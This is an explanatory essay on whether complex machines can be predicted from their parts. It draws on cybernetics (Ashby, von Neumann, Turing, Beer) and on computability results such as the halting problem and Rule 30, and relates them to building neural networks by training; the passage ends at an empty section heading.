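# Why complex machines can behave in ways their parts do not let us predict, and the case for building them by search

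## What would it mean to predict a machine from its parts?

From the late 1940s, several mathematicians, psychiatrists and engineers, most of them working in or near a field called cybernetics, argued that a machine with enough interacting parts will do things that nobody can work out from a description of those parts. Some of them concluded that planning such a machine piece by piece is hopeless, and that engineers should instead try out arrangements and keep the ones that come closer to the behaviour they want. Cybernetics has since broken up as a field, but the argument now applies to today's neural networks, whose inner settings no engineer chooses.

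Cybernetics was the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the name in 1947 from the Greek word for a steersman, as Asaro recounts in *An historical essay on cybernetics*. During the Second World War, Wiener and two colleagues had worked on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. It never worked very well, but working on it convinced them of the importance of feedback, in which a device registers the result of its action and corrects the next one, as a thermostat does with heating. The Macy Foundation sponsored ten conferences, starting in 1946, that brought together engineers, mathematicians, physiologists, psychologists and anthropologists. A smaller British group, the Ratio Club, met from 1949 and included Alan Turing and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Cybernetics dissolved as a separate field during the 1970s, though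 Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, regards today's research on complex systems as a revival and extension of it.

### Machines, states and couplings

The cyberneticians used the word "machine" very broadly, for any system whose present state and input together determine its next state, whatever it is made of. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes a theory of machines that studies "ways of behaving" rather than things, so a regular oscillation is the same object of study whether a wheel or an electric circuit produces it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Machine* records nearly the same definition from Ashby in 1961. By this definition, a clock, a computer program and a colony of bacteria that doubles every hour are all machines. Where chance is involved, as with a roulette wheel, the state determines only the probability of each outcome.

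A state is a well-defined condition that can be recognised if it recurs. Ashby imagines an experimenter who releases a 40 cm pendulum at 30° and records its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30°, 10° and −24°, where the minus sign marks the other side. To check the second step, the experimenter holds the pendulum at 10° and releases it, and a quarter of a second later it is at 3°. Since 10° can lead to either −24° or 3°, the current angle alone does not determine the next one. The pendulum is still predictable, but the experimenter has left out its velocity. If the state includes both angle and velocity, each state has exactly one successor. An apparent failure of prediction can come from an incomplete description of the state, which is worth ruling out before attributing it to complexity.

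Most machines of interest are made of parts, each of which is a smaller machine with its own states and input. Coupling two parts means using the output of one as the input of the other, without changing how either works internally. A machine's structure is its parts and how they connect, and its behaviour is what the whole machine does over time. Predicting a machine from its parts means working out its behaviour from its structure.

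### Two switches

A machine with two parts is enough to illustrate the question. Switches A and B can each be 0 or 1, and both update at the same tick of a clock. At each tick, A takes the value its input had just before, and B takes the opposite of the value its input had just before. Tested separately with a constant input, each switch settles on one value. If the input is 0, A goes to 0 and stays there, while B goes to 1 and stays there.

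Now suppose the two are connected, so that at each tick A copies B's last state and B takes the opposite of A's last state. If both start at 0, A copies B's 0 and B takes the opposite of A's 0, so the pair moves to (0,1), with A's state written first. At the next tick A copies B's 1 and B stays at 1, which gives (1,1). Then B drops to 0, giving (1,0), and at the next tick A drops to 0, which returns the pair to (0,0). The cycle repeats forever. The pair can't settle in any state, because A would have to both equal B and differ from it.

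Neither switch cycles when tested alone, so the cycle comes from the coupling. Keeping the same two switches and moving only the wires shows how much the coupling matters. Each switch can take its input from the other or from itself, which makes four possible wirings.

| A's input comes from | B's input comes from | What the pair does |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | Cycles through (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0) |
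| B | B | Ends up alternating between (0,1) and (1,0) |
| A | A | Comes to rest at (0,1) or (1,0) |
| A | B | A never changes, B flips at every tick |

A list of the parts therefore does not determine how the whole behaves, and Ashby drew the same conclusion for machines in general. But given both the parts and the wiring, everything in the table can be worked out in a few lines. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* sets a close variant of the four-step cycle as a beginner's exercise. It uses numbers instead of switches, and at each step the new a is the old b and the new b is minus the old a.

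Writers on complex systems call a behaviour emergent when the whole system shows it but no single part does. The four-step cycle is emergent in this sense. It may well surprise someone who has only seen the switches individually, but it can be derived. When a machine is large and nobody has tried to derive its behaviour, it is easy to mistake unexpected behaviour for behaviour that cannot be derived.

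### How the task grows

A complete account of how two switches behave is a list of four lines, one for each joint state. Each line gives the state that comes next. Every further two-state part doubles the list, so n parts have 2^n joint states. Ten parts have 1,024. Three hundred parts, a very small machine by the standards of electronics, have about 2 × 10^90, and a computer writing a billion billion lines a second would need more than 10^64 years to finish the list.

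Predicting the next state of a machine of 300 switches takes only 300 small calculations, one for each part. Predicting a thousand ticks takes 300,000, which a laptop does in an instant. But the complete list of the machine's 2 × 10^90 states is too long to make, and that list would be the most direct way to answer any question about all the states at once, such as whether any starting state leads to a breakdown.

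Waiting to see does not settle such a question either. With a constant input, a determinate machine of N states runs out of new states and returns to an earlier one within N ticks, then repeats itself from there. This takes at most four ticks for the two switches, but it could take up to about 2 × 10^90 ticks for 300 switches. Someone who has watched the larger machine for a year without a breakdown may therefore have seen almost nothing of what it can do.

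But the number of joint states measures the length of the list, not how hard the machine is to predict. A machine made of 300 copies of switch B, each with its input wired to its own output, has the same 2 × 10^90 joint states, yet one short sentence covers them all: every switch flips at every tick. So a machine's size alone does not show that we can't deduce its behaviour. Whether we can depends largely on whether such a sentence exists and whether anyone can find it.

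### Three ways of knowing what a machine will do

That sentence is an example of shortcut prediction, working out what a machine will do with less effort than running it or a copy of it. The two coupled switches also allow a shortcut. Their cycle has four steps and a million is divisible by four, so after a million ticks they are back where they started. For the bacteria, the shortcut is the formula n × 2^t, which gives the size of a colony of n after t hours without working through each hour in turn.

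Step-by-step simulation takes more work but less insight. One applies the rules to the starting state, then applies them again to each result. Ashby insisted that this is always possible for a determinate machine whose rules and starting state are known. He pointed out that when mathematicians call an equation unsolvable, they mean only that a certain restricted set of operations yields no solution. The sequence of states can still be computed one state at a time, though the work grows with every further step one wants to know about.

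Observation means running the actual machine and watching what it does. It requires no knowledge of the inside, but the machine must exist, and someone must be able to accept the consequences of whatever it does. Observation is the only method available for a black box, a system known only through its inputs and outputs because its inside is hidden or too complicated to use. The term comes from electrical engineering, and the box was sometimes a physical one. For example, when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong, someone had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. The investigator has only a record of what went in and what came out, and Ashby argued that everything one can learn from the box is a reworking of that record.

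If we cover switch B with a lid, the pair becomes a small black box. The observer sees only A, which reads 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. After a 0, A sometimes stays at 0 and sometimes changes to 1, so it looks unpredictable, much as the pendulum did. The observer can predict A by looking further back, because it is always the opposite of what it was two ticks before. This observer will say that the box has a memory. A colleague who can see B will say that it doesn't need one, because the present state of both switches is enough to predict the next. Each is right about the system they can see. The observer can't tell from the record what is under the lid, because indefinitely many mechanisms would produce the same record.

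Simulation and observation predict well what a machine will do in a single run, from a given starting state with a given input. They can't cover every input unless the machine is small enough to test exhaustively. Otherwise they supply only samples, and a sample without failures does not rule out a failure on the next input. For larger machines, a statement that holds for every input has to come from reasoning about the structure, as the sentence about the 300 flipping switches does. Such a statement need not be detailed. Ashby gives the example of astrophysicists studying a cluster of 20,000 stars. The path of every star would fill volumes of numerical tables, but the astrophysicists mainly want to know whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc.

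### Design, search and trained networks

Knowledge-based design means choosing each part because the designer understands what it will contribute to the whole. Suppose an engineer wants a lamp that stays off for two ticks and on for two. The engineer reasons that a loop with one inversion can never come to rest and that two switches in the loop delay the signal by two ticks, so the lamp will change every two ticks. The engineer therefore cross-connects A and B and puts the lamp on A.

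Search means testing configurations and keeping those that come closer to the wanted behaviour. Choosing which to keep and which to reject is called selection. An engineer can run all four wirings and keep the one that makes the lamp blink correctly, without having to know why it does. With 300 switches, each of which can take its input from any of the 300, there are 300^300 wirings, or roughly 10^743. No search can try them all, so it has to move from tolerable wirings to better ones.

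An artificial neural network is a machine made of many simple units. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum (a common one replaces any negative sum with zero) and passes the result to other units. The weights are the couplings, since they determine how strongly one unit affects the next. Engineers choose the number of units and their layout, but an automatic procedure called training sets the weights, which number in the billions in a large language model.

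The usual procedure is gradient descent. The weights start at random values. A program runs the network on examples, measures the error, which is how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and calculates how steeply the error would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these steps many times. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η × ∂E/∂w, where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is its slope with respect to w, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

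A network with one weight shows how this works. Suppose the network multiplies its input by w, and its only example is an input of 2 with a target output of 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so with η at 0.1 the weight rises to 2.6 and the squared error falls to 0.64. Another step takes the weight to 2.92 and the error below 0.03. The weight is approaching 3, a value nobody supplied. This is search in the sense just given, but it isn't blind, because the slope indicates which way to move before the next trial.

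A trained network is an unusual kind of black box because its parts and the connections between them are known exactly. Every weight is stored in a file, every unit does simple arithmetic, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the network on any input. But training does not produce a general account of what the network will do.

One of the cybernetic argument's two claims is that the behaviour of a sufficiently complex machine cannot be deduced from its parts. If "parts" leaves out the couplings, the claim is true, as the two switches show, but not very interesting. If "parts" includes the couplings, and simulation counts as deduction, the claim is false of any determinate machine whose rules and starting state are known, at least for someone with unlimited time. A claim between these two is worth arguing about, namely that there is no quicker way than simulation to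 predict what a complex machine will do, or none that people can find, whether for a single run or for all inputs at once.

The other claim is that search is therefore the better way to build. Besides the lack of shortcuts, this claim requires that design depends on the kind of deduction complex machines rule out, and that a finite number of trials can show whether a machine nobody understands will do what its builders want. John von Neumann accepted in 1948 that a machine's behaviour may be impossible to deduce, but he did not recommend search.

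## Why did the cyberneticians think complex machines escape prediction?

The cyberneticians had no common argument that complex machines escape prediction. Some worried that a description of such a machine would have to be very long, and others that people work out very little of what a description implies. The difference matters because only some of their reasons still hold for an engineer who has the full wiring diagram and a fast computer.

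### Von Neumann on the length of descriptions

The most careful argument comes from von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design early electronic computers. He made it in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture to brain researchers in Pasadena on 20 September 1948. He left the chemistry of nerve cells to the physiologists and treated each cell as a black box with fixed responses, so that he could study what happens when many are joined together.

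Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, had already worked out a theory of such networks. In the version that von Neumann described, each idealised neuron has a threshold of one or two. It fires one time step after at least that many of its excitatory inputs are active together, provided that none of its inhibitory inputs is active. Three neurons with threshold one can carry out the description "fire when exactly one of two lamps is lit". The first takes lamp 1 as an excitatory input and lamp 2 as an inhibitory one, so it fires for lamp 1 alone. The second has these connections reversed, so it fires for lamp 2 alone. The third takes excitatory inputs from the first two and fires if either of them did.

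McCulloch and Pitts showed that some finite network of these neurons can produce any behaviour that can be defined completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann thought this put an end to the claim that certain functions of the nervous system are too complicated for any mechanism, because anyone who specified such a function exactly would also have shown that a machine can perform it.

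But the result leaves open how many words the definition needs. A geometer can define a triangle in one line. People also recognise triangles that have curved or broken sides, or that show only as a patch of shading, and including each of these makes the definition longer. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of recognising visual likeness in general, which von Neumann called visual analogy. He saw no basis for saying whether a description of that would fill thousands of volumes, millions, or some impractical number. He suggested that the connections of the visual brain might themselves be the simplest statement of what visual analogy is.

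Von Neumann went further in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which form the first part of his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He roughly estimated that the part of the brain that deals with vision, about a fifth of the whole, is a network of two billion relays, and he thought it far from clear that anything simpler than the network would describe what it does. More generally, he held that it is easier to describe a simple object and predict its properties than to build it. For very complicated objects he suspected the reverse, that "doing a thing is quicker than describing it".

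The wording of the lectures may not be exactly von Neumann's. The recording was poor, he never edited the typescript, and Arthur Burks, who prepared the book after his death, had to reconstruct many passages. Von Neumann also based the reversal on a theorem he attributed to the logician Kurt Gödel, but Burks knew of no such theorem. Burks wrote to Gödel, who guessed that von Neumann meant Gödel's result that no language of a certain kind can define truth for its own sentences. A full account of such a language needs concepts more abstract than those the language contains. But Gödel added that this does not determine how many symbols the account needs, and that the more abstract account could well be shorter. If he identified the theorem correctly, it does not support a claim about length. Gödel thought Turing's work on universal computing machines might better show what von Neumann had in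 mind, in which case the conjecture would be a mathematical question.

Even if the conjecture is true, someone with the wiring diagram of a visual brain and a large enough computer could run the diagram on any picture and see what comes out. But they might never have a shorter account that covers all pictures at once, like the sentence that covers the 300 flipping switches. This is a serious problem for knowledge-based design, because a designer normally starts from a statement of what the machine should do, and has nothing to start from if the shortest complete statement is the finished machine.

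After the Pasadena lecture, the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether there was a catch in the phrase about putting things into words. Von Neumann replied that a purely descriptive account of everything the nervous system visibly does might take ten or twenty years to write. One could then draw a network that matched the description, but he suspected that it would be much larger than a brain, and possibly too large to fit into the physical universe. This is slightly at odds with the lecture, in which the length of the description was itself the obstacle. In either case, it seems one cannot get from a list of behaviours to a machine of reasonable size.

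### Why von Neumann wanted a theory first

Von Neumann thought engineers needed a better theory, and he did not tell them to replace specification with trial and error. The two largest computers of the day had about 20,000 switching elements each, while he estimated that the nervous system had ten billion neurons. He gave two physical reasons for the gap, the bulk and unreliability of the components, and one intellectual reason, the lack of a proper theory of automata. Engineers had managed with rough, empirical methods because their machines were only moderately large. Without a very advanced theory, he thought it unlikely that they could build much more complex machines, and inconceivable that they could build anything as complex as the human nervous system.

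Much of von Neumann's concern was with errors. A fast computer might perform 10^12 operations on a typical problem, and a mistake in one of them could ruin the result. The chance of failure in a single operation therefore had to be well below one in 10^12, but telephone engineers considered a relay excellent if it failed about once in 10^9 operations. Organisms keep working with faulty parts and repair them over time, whereas computer engineers stopped the machine at the first sign of a fault, which von Neumann called overcaution "generated by ignorance".

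In the discussion he gave an example of how theory can help even when nobody knows which component will fail, or when. A machine that errs once in 10^10 operations will make about 100 errors on a problem of 10^12 operations, so it is useless for that problem. If three such machines work in step, compare their results after every operation, and continue with the majority's value, they give a wrong answer or stop only when two of them err on the same operation. For any one pair, the chance of this is 10^−10 × 10^−10, or 10^−20, per operation. There are three pairs, so the chance over the whole problem is 10^12 × 3 × 10^−20, about one in 33 million.

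The biologist Paul Weiss objected that the nervous system also copes with injuries that no one could have foreseen. Von Neumann answered that a designer has to foresee only the kinds of error that can occur. If a circuit works as long as no resistor drifts more than 10 per cent from its standard value, it will survive any disturbance, however strange, that keeps the resistors within that limit. An engineer can therefore deduce something useful about a whole machine from facts about its parts, without tracing its behaviour in detail.

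This is an incomplete case against tinkering, though. Von Neumann gave reasons to think that larger machines would need a theory of errors, but he didn't show that trial and error can't produce such machines, and the brain he admired had come about without any theory. When Weiss brought up evolution, von Neumann declined to explain how it had reached any given point. The closest he came was to say that arbitrary changes to the instructions in his design for a self-reproducing machine would resemble mutations and would usually be lethal.

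### Turing on surprise

In notes published in 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing (1950) took up a version of this objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he hadn't calculated what to expect or had calculated in a hurry. For example, he would assume that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, forget that he had assumed it, and then be surprised by the result.

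Turing thought the objection rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it grasps the fact. Most consequences have to be worked out, so a person can know a machine's rules without knowing how it will behave. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing mentions the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. That description completely determines the answer, but most people have to try several numbers before they reach 81.

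This explains why people who know the rules can still be surprised. It gives no reason to think the behaviour can't be derived, since Turing would have got the voltage right if he had been more careful. He expected his critic to reply that the surprise comes from a creative mental act by the human and is no credit to the machine, and he did not pursue that dispute.

The paper also describes a small program Turing had written for the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, the computer returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. Testing all of the about 10^16 possible inputs, at two seconds each, would take more than 600 million years.

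Turing was answering the argument that people can't be machines because no set of rules governs what they do. He replied that we may not have found the laws of human behaviour. If a thousand years of observation would not reveal the rule behind a tiny program, then failing to find such laws is poor evidence that there are none. But anyone taking up his challenge sees only the program's inputs and outputs. Someone who had the program could work out any reply by following its instructions. So the example shows how hard it can be to infer a machine's workings from its behaviour, which is a different task from deducing behaviour from known parts. The machine also resists prediction from outside even though a person designed it in the ordinary way.

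Turing came closer to the question of parts when he discussed machines that learn. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. A schoolteacher is in much the same position with a pupil. Turing contrasted learning machines with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

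### Walter's tortoises

Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, got surprising behaviour out of far fewer parts. In the late 1940s he began building small three-wheeled robots, which he called tortoises and later described in *The Living Brain* (1953). Each had two electronic valves in place of nerve cells, a light sensor that turned with the steering, a contact switch that closed when the shell hit something, a driving motor and a steering motor. In the dark the steering motor kept turning, so the robot wandered in loops. A moderate light stopped the steering and the robot drove towards it, while a very bright light made it turn away.

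A small lamp on the front of the robot lit up whenever the steering motor was running. Walter had added it as an indicator, but in front of a mirror it also affected the steering. When the sensor detected the lamp's reflection, the steering stopped and the lamp went off. With the reflection gone, both came back on. The robot stayed in front of the mirror, flickering and jigging, and Walter remarked that if an animal did this, people might accept it as evidence of some self-awareness.

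The mirror dance is unexpected, but anyone who knows the circuit can derive it in a few lines. It has the same form as the cycle of the two coupled switches, a loop with one inversion and a delay. The surprise came from outside the robot's shell, where the mirror coupled the lamp to the sensor. No diagram of the robot would include that coupling, so to predict how a machine that moves around will behave, a designer also has to know what it will meet.

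### Ashby on emergence

Ashby gave his readers a very similar case as an exercise. A machine has a photoelectric cell among its inputs and a lamp among its outputs, and he asked whether it would behave differently if someone placed a mirror so that changes in the lamp affected the cell. He expected readers to notice that the mirror adds a coupling, and his general view of emergence rests on the same idea. If someone studies several black boxes separately until they know how each will respond to every input in every state, and then connects them in a known pattern, the behaviour of the whole is determinate and predictable. The whole therefore has no emergent properties, in the sense of properties that nobody could have predicted from the parts and their couplings.

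Ashby tested this against three standard examples. Ammonia and hydrogen chloride are gases, but together they form a solid. Carbon, hydrogen and oxygen are practically tasteless, but their compound sugar is sweet. None of the twenty or so amino acids in a bacterium reproduces itself, but the bacterium does. In each case, he argued, the person making the prediction knows hardly anything about the parts. They know little about ammonia except that it is a gas. A full study of a single molecule would cover every combination of electrical and mechanical forces that can act on it and every state it can be in. Someone who had studied the amino acids this fully could predict that the bacterium would reproduce itself.

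Nobody could carry out that study in 1956, but von Neumann had already derived self-reproduction for an imaginary machine. In his design, automaton A builds any machine from a description of it, and automaton B copies descriptions. A control unit, C, makes A build the machine described and B copy the description, then puts the copy into the new machine and releases that machine. Given a description of A, B and C joined together, they produce a second complete machine with its own copy of the description. None of the three units can reproduce itself alone, but the whole can, and this follows from what each unit does and how they are connected, as Ashby's account requires.

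Ashby used rubber to show how different a whole can be from its parts. For years chemists looked for what makes the rubber molecule contract, and they found that nothing does. A single molecule does not contract when it is stretched and released. In a piece of rubber, the molecules jostle each other and force most of them into less than their full length. Ashby compared this to a rope laid out straight on a crowded beach, whose ends soon move closer together. A chemist who expects each molecule to behave like a small piece of rubber will be wrong, but the contraction still follows from how the molecules interact.

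This argument depends on having studied each part completely. Turing's program would count as one black box in Ashby's scheme, and nobody could finish studying it from outside. Knowing how the parts are connected doesn't always bring much insight either. An engineer can learn a good deal about a system of two parts that affect each other by studying the feedback between them. But four parts that all affect each other form twenty loops, and Ashby warned that knowing the properties of all twenty does not give complete information about the system, which has to be treated as a whole.

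Ashby also accepted that the calculations can become too long to do. Newton's theory solves every gravitational problem in principle, he noted, but applying it to half a dozen bodies took too much work to be practical. He called a system "very large" if it was too large for some particular observer, with particular resources, to observe or calculate completely. An ordinary laptop can now follow half a dozen orbiting bodies step by step, so by this definition a system that was very large for an astronomer in 1956 may not be for a student today.

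### Beer's exceedingly complex systems

Stafford Beer worked in the British steel industry in the 1950s and founded what he called management cybernetics. His first book, *Cybernetics and Management* (1959), sorted systems by how complex they are and by whether their behaviour is determinate or only probable. The table shows a selection of his examples.

| | Simple | Complex but describable | Exceedingly complex |
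|---|---|---|---|
| Determinate | Window catch | Digital computer | None |
| Probabilistic | Tossing a penny | Stockholding in industry | Brain, company, economy |

The empty cell shows that Beer's classification depended on more than the number of states. The machine of 300 switches has 2 × 10^90 states, but it is determinate, and a list of its switches and their wires describes it. A company has fewer parts than many computers, but its staff come and go, its competitors react to what it does, and chance affects all of them, so a wiring diagram of the company would be out of date before anyone finished it. Von Neumann worried about a different obstacle, because he was thinking of a brain whose connections might all be known. That brain could still be simulated, at least in principle, whereas Beer's company has no complete and lasting set of rules to simulate.

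The scheme sorts systems, but it doesn't prove that those in the last column are beyond knowledge. It doesn't specify how many parts, or how much chance, would make a complex system exceedingly complex. Chance alone doesn't prevent prediction, since we can predict roughly how many heads will come up in a thousand tosses of a penny, even though we can't predict any single toss.

### Was cybernetics a science of the unknowable?

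*The Science of the Unknowable* (Pickering, 2006) treats Beer's last column as the key to British cybernetics as a whole. Pickering, a sociologist and historian of science, argues that the cyberneticians believed some systems are unknowable in principle and can always surprise us, so we have to adapt to them as they change. Designers of ordinary information systems, in his account, assume the world is regular and expect to control it by collecting enough data. He illustrates the cyberneticians' view with Ashby's homeostat of 1948, an electrical device that reset its own circuits at random until it was stable again, without building a model of what had disturbed it.

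This fits Beer fairly well. Pickering records that he compared most enterprises to a car at full speed whose driver keeps watching the rear-view mirror. Beer also drew the practical conclusion that von Neumann had avoided. He wanted a controller for an automatic factory, but wrote that drawing up a blueprint for it "is just what we do not want to do". He looked instead for natural systems that already had enough variety of behaviour and only needed to be constrained.

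Beer doubted that anyone could know a company completely, but he still went to considerable trouble to collect current data on one. By 1960 he had set up a trial version of his scheme at Templeborough Rolling Mills, a steelworks. According to Pickering, clerks there processed each day's figures into twelve variables, six for the state of the mill and six for its economic surroundings, and human managers still made the decisions.

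Ashby's book gives the interpretation much less support. It restricts cybernetics to behaviour that is regular, determinate or reproducible, and presents cybernetic principles that designers can use to build machines that match the brain's powers of regulation. Ashby attributes the apparent novelty of emergent behaviour to incomplete knowledge of the parts, which removes the mystery that a science of the unknowable would need. When the full calculation is too long, he recommends asking a simpler question that has a definite answer. He hoped that topology, a branch of mathematics that can describe the general form of a system's behaviour without the details, would help psychologists find such questions about the brain.

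Pickering singles out the law of requisite variety as Ashby's key result on control. It holds that a controller can succeed only if it has at least as much variety, meaning as many possible states, as its environment. Ashby's first homeostats had 25 settings each, and by this law one of them might fail when connected to a device with twice as many. An engineer can work this out in advance by counting states, without knowing which disturbances will come. The law therefore allows a modest kind of shortcut prediction, which makes it an odd central result for a science of the unknowable.

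Pickering is right that the homeostat copes with disturbances without representing them, but Ashby, who built it, knew how its circuits worked. Ashby's remarks on very large systems give Pickering some support, since they allow that a given observer may never be able to study such a system fully. But Ashby attributes this to the observer's limited means. Pickering goes further and treats unknowability as a feature of the world, and his evidence for this comes from Beer.

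## Is the limit one of principle or only of practice?

Some mathematical results bear on the disagreement between Ashby and Pickering because they hold for any observer, however well equipped. Turing proved the oldest of these in 1936, when he showed that no general method can answer a certain ordinary-sounding question about machines.

### Questions with no general method

In its usual modern form, the question is whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. Suppose a checker could take any program and input and always correctly answer "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use it to build a second program, D, which takes the text of a program and runs the checker on that program with its own text as input. D then loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of the checker's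 answer. The checker is therefore wrong about D, so nobody can write a checker that is always correct.

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs compute, such as whether a program squares every number it receives. Given any program P and input x, a programmer can write a program Q that runs P on x, discards the result, and then squares Q's own input. Q squares every number it receives if P stops on x, and otherwise never reaches the squaring step. Anyone with a general test for squaring could apply it to Q and learn whether P stops on x, so there can't be such a test. The same argument covers any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or what a program does in its first thousand steps, which anyone can find out by running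 it.

The same problem can arise in machines with very simple parts. The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three of them are. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) recounts Conway's proof that patterns on this grid can act as logic gates, and that enough of these gates make a computer able to run any program. So no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the activity will eventually settle down.

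Both theorems concern methods that must work for all programs. For a particular program, someone may well be able to prove whether it stops. The theorems also give search no advantage over design. If a search can return any program, its user would want a general test of what the result does, but Rice showed that no such test exists.

The proofs also assume unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A finite machine with constant input starts repeating itself within as many ticks as it has states, so we can find out whether it ever stops by running it for that long. With n switches this can take 2^n ticks, and some machines use nearly all of them. For example, a 300-switch binary counter that starts at zero, adds one per tick and stops when every switch is at 1 will run for about 2 × 10^90 ticks.

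But anyone who recognises the wiring as a counter can work out that figure in one line. Most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this sort of growth for every wiring, though nobody has proved it. So the halting theorem is no barrier in principle for finite machines, but the method that gets around it may be useless in practice.

### Two rules of equal simplicity

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to learn its state after a million steps than to work through them all. In Pioneer Works' *Picture This*, he recalls beginning to understand the idea after looking at a picture of a system called Rule 30.

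Rule 30 is an elementary cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update together. Each cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so a rule is a list of eight next states, one for each combination, and there are 2^8 = 256 such rules.

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
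|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state under Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Next state under Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rules differ in only two entries, and each rule's number is its row read in binary. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, an operation called exclusive-or and written ⊕. Under Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both 0, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state.

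Rule 90 has a shortcut. Take five neighbouring cells a, b, c, d and e, and write ⊕ for exclusive-or. After one step, b's place holds a ⊕ c and d's place holds c ⊕ e. After a second step, c's place holds (a ⊕ c) ⊕ (c ⊕ e). The two c's cancel, leaving a ⊕ e, so two steps of Rule 90 amount to one step of the same rule with neighbours two places away. Repeating the argument shows that four steps amount to one step with neighbours four places away. In general, a cell's value after 2^k steps is the exclusive-or of the starting values of the two cells 2^k places to either side.

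To find one cell's value after 2^20 steps, a little over a million, a step-by-step simulation has to update every cell that could have influenced it, which takes about a trillion updates. The shortcut takes one operation on two starting cells. For other numbers of steps, we write the number as a sum of powers of two and apply the shortcut once for each. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so a cell's value after exactly a million steps is the exclusive-or of 2^7 = 128 starting cells.

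This shortcut works because each starting cell's influence passes through the automaton independently of the others, and the influences can be combined at the end. Under Rule 30, whether the right neighbour matters depends on the state of the centre cell, so the influences don't separate and the shortcut fails. This doesn't prove that no other shortcut exists.

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 30. If the first row contains a single 1, Rule 90 makes that cell 0 at every later step, while Rule 30 takes it through 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and onwards without any obvious pattern. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) counted 500,025,038 ones among the cell's first billion values under Rule 30. He offered a prize for settling whether computing the nth value always takes work at least proportional to n, so the irreducibility of Rule 30 was then still a conjecture.

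The two automata have the same number of cells, connected in the same way, and their rules are equally short, so the number of parts can't explain why only one has a known shortcut.

### Is there a critical size?

In *Prediction, Complexity and Randomness*, Trautteur (1972) restated von Neumann's conjecture about descriptions as the claim that, above a threshold of complexity, it is simpler to say how an object is made than what it does.

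Trautteur, a computer scientist, took the objects to be Turing machines, idealised computers that print symbols on an output tape. A machine's structural complexity, p, is its size. The choice of measure is fairly free, provided that only finitely many machines have any given size and there is a procedure for listing them. Machine B predicts machine A if, given A's starting condition and the stretch of output wanted, B prints that stretch in fewer operations than A takes to reach it. (B may fail on some early stretches.) A's behavioural complexity is the size of the smallest machine that predicts it, or A's own size if no smaller machine does:

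behavioural complexity of A = the smaller of p(A) and the least p(B) among machines B that predict A

When the two complexities are equal, A has what Trautteur called the von Neumann property, meaning that no machine simpler than A predicts it.

No size threshold separates machines that have a simpler predictor from those with the von Neumann property, which nothing simpler can predict. If a machine has a predictor, adding enough useless parts to the machine makes it larger than the predictor without changing its output, so arbitrarily large machines can have simpler predictors. The smallest machines all have the von Neumann property because nothing is smaller, although von Neumann expected simple objects to be easy to describe. Trautteur showed that infinitely many larger machines have the property too, so both kinds continue to occur as size increases.

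This notion of prediction is very weak, because any gain in speed counts. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that for any machine, one can build another that does the same work faster by a constant factor, roughly by handling several symbols at once. A predictor in Trautteur's sense might take 500 million operations to produce what the original produces in a billion, which few people would call a forecast. A machine with the von Neumann property can also have faster predictors, as long as none is simpler.

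A stricter standard, such as one that required savings like Rule 90's, would count fewer machines as predictable. It still wouldn't bring back the threshold, because padding works on any machine that has a predictor. A defender of von Neumann could object that padding makes a machine bigger but not more complicated in the sense he meant. I think this objection is fair, because the measure applies to the machine as built, not to the simplest machine that does the same job.

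Strings of symbols come closer to what von Neumann had in mind. Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed calling a string random if no program much shorter than the string can print it. Most strings are random in this sense. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2^(n−9) programs at least ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500 can be printed by such a program. The same counting argument shows that most wiring diagrams picked at random have no description much shorter than themselves. But the machines people study are not picked at random, and Trautteur suggested that most of them do have simpler predictors if Herbert Simon was right that complex systems are usually hierarchical.

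### A physical limit on computing

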